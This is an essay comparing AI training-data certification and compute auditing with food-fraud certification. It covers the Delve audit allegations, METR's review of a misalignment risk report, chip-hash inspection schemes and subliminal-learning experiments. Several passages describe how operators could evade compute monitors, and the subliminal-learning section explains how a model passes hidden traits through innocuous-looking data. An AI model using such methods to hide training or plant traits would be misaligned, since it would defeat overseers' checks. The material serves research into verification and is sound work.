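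To be certified by Fairly Trained, a developer pays a fee that rises with its revenue and submits a written account of where its data came from, how it checks the rights and what records it keeps. Fairly Trained reviews the account but doesn't test the model, and a test couldn't show whether the model was trained on a licensed copy of a book or a pirated one. A better check would be to pick some licensors at random and ask whether they signed the contracts. They have their own copies and, unlike the developer, no reason to invent a contract.

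Fairly Trained therefore works much like an organic certifier that never visits the farms. So far this may matter less than it seems, because the label mainly attracts developers who built their business on licensed data. One of the first companies it certified, the image company Bria AI, also got B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness for its summaries in the Dublin assessment. If the label became valuable enough for large companies to want it, more applicants would have something to hide.

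ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company hires a certifier to audit its policies and check whether staff follow them. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. One of the standard's controls calls for a documented process for recording where data came from, so an auditor may ask to see that process. The certificate doesn't confirm that any particular model's record is complete, or identify the model's parent. Most of the certificates in the Chinese cases were also for management systems.

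### Delve

Software companies already rely heavily on paid certificates of this sort. A company that stores other firms' data usually has to show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant describes its security controls and says whether they work. Getting a report normally takes six to twelve months. Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, offered to get companies one in days using AI.

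In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers, writing as DeepDelver in *Delve*, accused the company Delve of fraud. They said that becoming compliant had mostly meant clicking "save" on forms that were already filled in, and alleged that Delve drafted the assessments and test results that an independent auditor is supposed to write. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve is accused of fabricating evidence and sending its customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports.

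The group based its case on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that the group examined 494 SOC 2 reports and said 493 were nearly identical. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputes the allegations and says the reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates.

Delve's explanation could account for much of the similarity. Two honest auditors who test whether staff use strong passwords might well describe the test in the same words. But it can't account for another allegation, described in Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, that the leaked drafts contained the auditor's complete conclusions and test results before the customer had supplied a description of its company or any evidence. A template can supply a test's wording in advance, but not its result. So the dates of the drafts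 matter more than the 493, and a court or a professional body could check them against Delve's own files.

The consequences so far have been mostly commercial. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and several customers said they were moving to rivals. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a less reliable source, also reports a class action and says Delve's chief executive called the whistleblower a hacker. None of these accounts reports a finding by a court or a professional accounting body, so the central charge remains an allegation.

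Even as an allegation, the case shows how little the buyers of such reports check. Hundreds of companies passed these documents to their own customers, each of whom saw one report and had no reason to find it odd. The repetition became visible only when somebody compared 494 of them. Constant's buyers were in the same position. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may also be legally liable.

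Repeating a small share of the tests would probably have settled the matter either way. If one in ten of the 494 reports described tests that nobody carried out, a reviewer who repeated the tests for 20 randomly chosen customers would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one false report.

### Audits of the largest developers

Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Comparable laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so Illinois's auditors will probably examine safety procedures. They would look at a model's training data or its base model only if the developer's own framework mentioned them.

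The most detailed proposal for such audits also concentrates on safety and security. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his colleagues suggested four levels of assurance. They range from a short audit with limited access to continuous checking meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor with access to a developer's files could also check lineage without much difficulty, by comparing the declared datasets with the training logs.

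How much an auditor learns would depend on that access. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published its review of a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

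Anthropic showed METR examples that it left out of the published report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Confidential access improved the review and made Anthropic look worse, which speaks well of both parties. But METR depended on what Anthropic supplied, and a less open company could have withheld the unfavorable examples.

METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so fees can't explain the limits of its review. But an unpaid reviewer can still lose its access if it offends the developer, which gives it some of the same reasons for leniency as a certifier that fears losing a client. METR's review shows little sign of leniency.

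### Paying, assigning and checking again

The best-supported remedy is the package from the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors were paid from a central pool, had randomly assigned clients and knew that someone would recheck some of their readings. None of the arrangements for AI has all three parts.

| Arrangement | Who pays the checker | Who chooses the checker | Does anyone repeat the check? |
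|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | The public | The law gives the job to the AI Office | No, and the office doesn't check specific content |
| California's AB 2013 | Nobody | Nobody | There is no check to repeat |
| Fairly Trained | The developer | The developer | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | The company | Accreditors review the certifier's work |
| SOC 2 report | The company | The company | Other accountants review the audit firm's files |
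| METR's review of Anthropic | METR's own funders | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | No |

The EU comes closest to independent checking, because the AI Office doesn't depend on developers' fees and developers can't choose a more lenient regulator. It lacks a repeat check, but adding one would take little staff time. If an official needed two weeks to compare one summary with the developer's internal records, checking a random fifth of the 80 summaries would take one person 32 weeks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. A shortage of staff is a reason to check a random sample instead of reading every form.

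Training data is easier to recheck than farming, because a developer that keeps its datasets can show them again a year later. Suppose 3% of the files in a supposedly licensed dataset are unlicensed. A second auditor who drew 100 files at random and asked for the contracts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one unlicensed file. The developer would have to publish a signed hash of the dataset beforehand. Otherwise, it could remove the unlicensed files between audits. Sampling would not reveal a pirated library that the developer had never declared. To find that, the auditor would need the training logs, one of the technical proofs of training, or a tip from an insider.

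Random assignment is harder because so few organisations can audit a frontier developer. If three firms audited six developers and an annual draw decided which firm audited which developer, a developer would get the same firm as the year before about a third of the time. Each firm would also have only two clients on average, so concern for its reputation would be a weak restraint. A firm with two equal clients that kept one by being lenient would save half its business. By the calculation used for food certifiers, this is profitable unless the chance of exposure and ruin is above 50%. The other two parts of the package are therefore more important.

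A common fund is the easiest part to set up. Illinois could charge each large developer a fee, pay the auditors a flat rate from the fund and keep part of the money for repeat checks. The first audits are more than a year away, so the state still has time to decide who hires the auditors.

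## Where does the comparison with food break down?

Remedies for food fraud apply to AI models only as far as a model's history resembles a crop's. Some differences make an AI auditor's job easier, and others remove checks that food inspectors rely on.

### What is easier with a model

Nobody will notice a sack of ordinary beans tipped into a silo of organic ones, but adding one undeclared book to a dataset changes its hash. An auditor can also re-run parts of a model's training, while nobody can regrow last year's crop.

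AI developers can keep complete records. Ten trillion tokens of text, the top of the middle range on the EU's form, take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives. By contrast, livestock had eaten most of Randy Constant's grain before anyone came to test it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that storing the text a large model processes would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Leading companies probably already track their computing closely to manage costs, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). A developer who has lost the records of a large training run therefore has a weaker excuse than a farmer who has lost a seed invoice.

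Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Most buyers of these chips are data-centre operators. An AI inspectorate would therefore have far fewer sites to keep track of than organic inspectors, who once had thousands of certified operations in India alone.

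### Copies, small runs and secrets

A farm can sell only what it grows or buys in, but data can be copied and reused without running out. A publisher that licenses its archive to five developers still has the archive, and each developer can train a hundred models on it. If the licence allowed only one model, an inspector could not detect the other 99 by looking for a shortfall in the data.

Small training runs are also easy to hide. Suppose the health company from the earlier example fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 clinical notes of 1,000 tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or about 5 × 10^17 in total. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could finish in eight minutes, and one a tenth as fast could finish in less than an hour and a half. Shavit acknowledges that monitoring large clusters won't catch such runs, which often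 need only consumer hardware. Anyone who has a model's weights can also copy them undetected.

Developers keep their data secret, and outsiders can't watch them load a dataset. Farmers have secrets too, but a neighbour can see their fields and a rival can see what they sell. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could trace a random sample of its data. For each item, the developer could show where it appears in a public dataset, have the supplier confirm the sale, or, if the data is machine-made, produce the program that generated it. They warn that a supplier might help the developer deceive.

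### Forged paperwork

To survive an audit, a forger needs invoices, contracts and logs that agree with one another. A language model can now write hundreds of them cheaply. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Documents Used in Fraud and Court Deception* (2026) describes a 27-year-old South Korean man who used AI to forge bank balance certificates and other documents that deceived investors, a judge and prosecutors. He avoided detention until a further investigation exposed him. The fraud totaled about 320 million won, or roughly $240,000.

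Evidence from trade is thinner. Trade Treasury Payments' *AI-generated fraud* describes an imagined scam in which AI produces the packing lists, quality certificates and tracking data for a shipment that never existed. Greeni Maheshwari, a management researcher quoted in RMIT Vietnam's *AI-driven trade fraud raises alarm for Vietnamese exporters*, says fraudsters increasingly use AI-generated emails and fake business identities. There seems to be no public case of an origin certificate or an audit file forged with AI. The alleged fabrication of audit reports at Delve doesn't count, because DeepDelver complained that the company's platform offered "little real automation or AI".

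In the Delve case, the near-identical wording of the reports made people suspicious, but a language model could word all 494 differently. Auditors would then have to rely more on records that the forger doesn't control, such as a licensor's own copy of a contract. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for data centres. The verifier would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matches those hashes. Records invented afterwards would probably not match, even if they were consistent with each other.

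### Counting computation

The nearest thing to a mass balance for AI counts computation. Chips can do only so many operations in a month, so an inspector can compare what a data centre could have done with what its owner declares. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and each can perform up to 10^15 operations a second. At 100% utilisation, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. If the company declares one training run of 10^24 operations, it still has to account for the other 1.6 × 10^24.

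Baker and colleagues report, though, that real chips run at from below 1% to about 90% of full speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have arranged it.

| Average utilisation | Operations performed | Left after a declared run of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 90% | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| 39% | 1.0 × 10^24 | Almost nothing |

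Training commonly reaches about 50% of the chips' peak performance. At that rate, the computation missing from the developer's declaration is about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At 39%, the same chips and declaration leave nothing unexplained. A developer could therefore hide spare capacity by claiming to be less efficient than it is, though one that really trains at 39% has none to hide. Drought creates the same problem for a farm's mass balance, because it lowers the yield inspectors should expect.

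An inspector can narrow the range by working out how fast the declared work should run, by estimating the number of operations from the electricity used, or by checking whether the chips' power use is consistent with the declared work. Each method has gaps. For example, power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

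Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the last method on one chip. A monitor built only from recordings of the declared work flagged nearly all the hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But the monitor needs an honest recording of the declared work, much as the tomato test needed authentic tomatoes from Xinjiang. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any false alarms that would warn the inspector.

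### From Shavit's proposal to audited totals

In Shavit's 2023 proposal, software built into each chip would hash the weights held in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days, and save the hash. Inspectors would pick chips at random and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to those weights, and inspectors would check the record by re-running parts of the training. Governments would also keep a directory of who owns each chip, so that nobody could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

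Shavit estimated that catching any training run of 10^25 operations, anywhere in the world, would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide. The number of inspections needed to catch a run of a given size rises in proportion to the number of chips, so 50 million chips would need about 1,160 inspectors. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so the worldwide total may already be much larger than 10 million.

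Newer proposals start with the developers' own records. Lifland (November 2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs audited figures on how companies use their chips. Auditors would have to check that the chips they can see are doing the declared work and that the company has no hidden chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log of who used each chip-hour and for what. The company would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. They think their basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

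In the example, 6% of the month's chip-hours equals 60 chips working all month. That may be accurate enough for a rule about large training runs, but the clinical fine-tune needed one chip for eight minutes.

Even a perfect count of a chip's operations would not show which data the company used. A chip does the same multiplications whether the words come from a licensed novel or a pirated one. At about six operations per weight per token, a run of 10^24 operations on a model with 100 billion weights processes about 1.7 trillion tokens. The count would be the same for one pass through 1.7 trillion tokens or ten passes through a tenth as many, regardless of who wrote them. Dean and Larsen's log includes dataset names for research work, but the developer enters them.

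Counting chip-hours can help expose secret training that took place before a recorded run began, because the chip-hours of a large secret run would be missing from the accounts. Few of these checks are ready for use. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that determined cheats could get around the chip and sensor methods until research made substantial progress. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss such methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

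### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Food contaminants are physical, so a laboratory that knows what to look for can often find them. A model can acquire a trait from training data in which an inspector would find nothing suspicious. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

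1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They throw out any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the punctuation between them.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

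The student model often says "cat", mainly when it shares a base model with its teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two students trained on the same million lists, all written by a Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller repeats showed the same gap.

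*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's love of cats corresponds to a particular shift in its internal activations, which also slightly changes the random numbers it writes. A student with the same base model can imitate those numbers by making the same shift, and it acquires the love of cats as well. In a different model, the same shift has less effect on the numbers written, so training pushes the student less strongly toward it.

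Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was better than its base model at counting letters, and students were trained on its filtered answers to general instructions. In one set-up, a student with the same base model as the teacher reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, compared with about 27% for the base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% scored by a control student of the same kind trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. Direct training raised this kind of student to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

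Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter used for fine-tuning and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions shown to the student. One student answered "wolf" 50% of the time when it saw the same opening instruction as in training and 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% before training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without adapters, and between models that differed in starting weights, training text or design. Those experiments used models that hadn't yet been trained to chat, which may explain part of the disagreement.

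In all these experiments, researchers planted the trait on purpose. They show that hidden inheritance is possible, not how often it happens by accident.

A label that certifies only that the training data is clean can miss habits passed on by the model that wrote the data. Suppose a health company fine-tunes model A on synthetic clinical notes written by another fine-tuned version of A. An inspector could read every note, find nothing wrong and truthfully certify the data, and the new model might still pick up a habit from the one that wrote the notes. A useful label would therefore have to include the name of the model that wrote the data and whether it shares a base model with the new one. The EU's form would let a developer leave out the model that wrote the data if it was never on the market.

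A different base model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which influence carried over between model families through ordinary prose, but mostly not through numbers. If the million written answers used to train model D had been lists of numbers, the start-up that trained it would have less reason to worry about hidden habits.

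### Would software, finance or nuclear safeguards fit better?

A model is a file, so software is the obvious alternative comparison. AI's hashes, signatures and bills of materials came from software, and food has little to add on whether a file has changed since the developer released it. But an engineer can read a program's source code and rebuild the program from it, while nobody can read the list of books a model was trained on from its weights. Software companies also rely on paid auditors to judge how a firm works, as with SOC 2 reports, and the Delve allegations suggest that these auditors have the same trouble as organic certifiers.

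Finance offers two practices that could help. A payment appears in the books of both the payer and the payee, so a false entry needs an accomplice or a second forgery. Licensing contracts work the same way, but a dataset copied without payment appears in nobody's accounts. The second practice is rewarding informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awards whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips help to collect, and Baker and colleagues put its awards for 2023 at $600 million. They point out that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees. A similar reward could persuade the person who loaded the pirated books to come forward.

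Nuclear safeguards are the closest match for checking computation. Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, just as the same chips can train a harmless or a dangerous model, so inspectors have to check how the equipment is used. The IAEA asks whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and Baker and colleagues built their scheme for AI on that distinction. The IAEA also keeps some of its detection methods secret, a practice organic certifiers could copy. But copying a model's weights, unlike stealing uranium, leaves nothing missing from the stock.

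Food is still a better guide than uranium to claims about training data. Uranium inspectors don't need to know whether the miner had permission to dig, but a novelist whose book was used to train a model objects that nobody asked her permission. Like claims about training data, organic and no-deforestation labels are promises about how something was obtained or produced, and food certifiers have decades of experience with how such promises fail.
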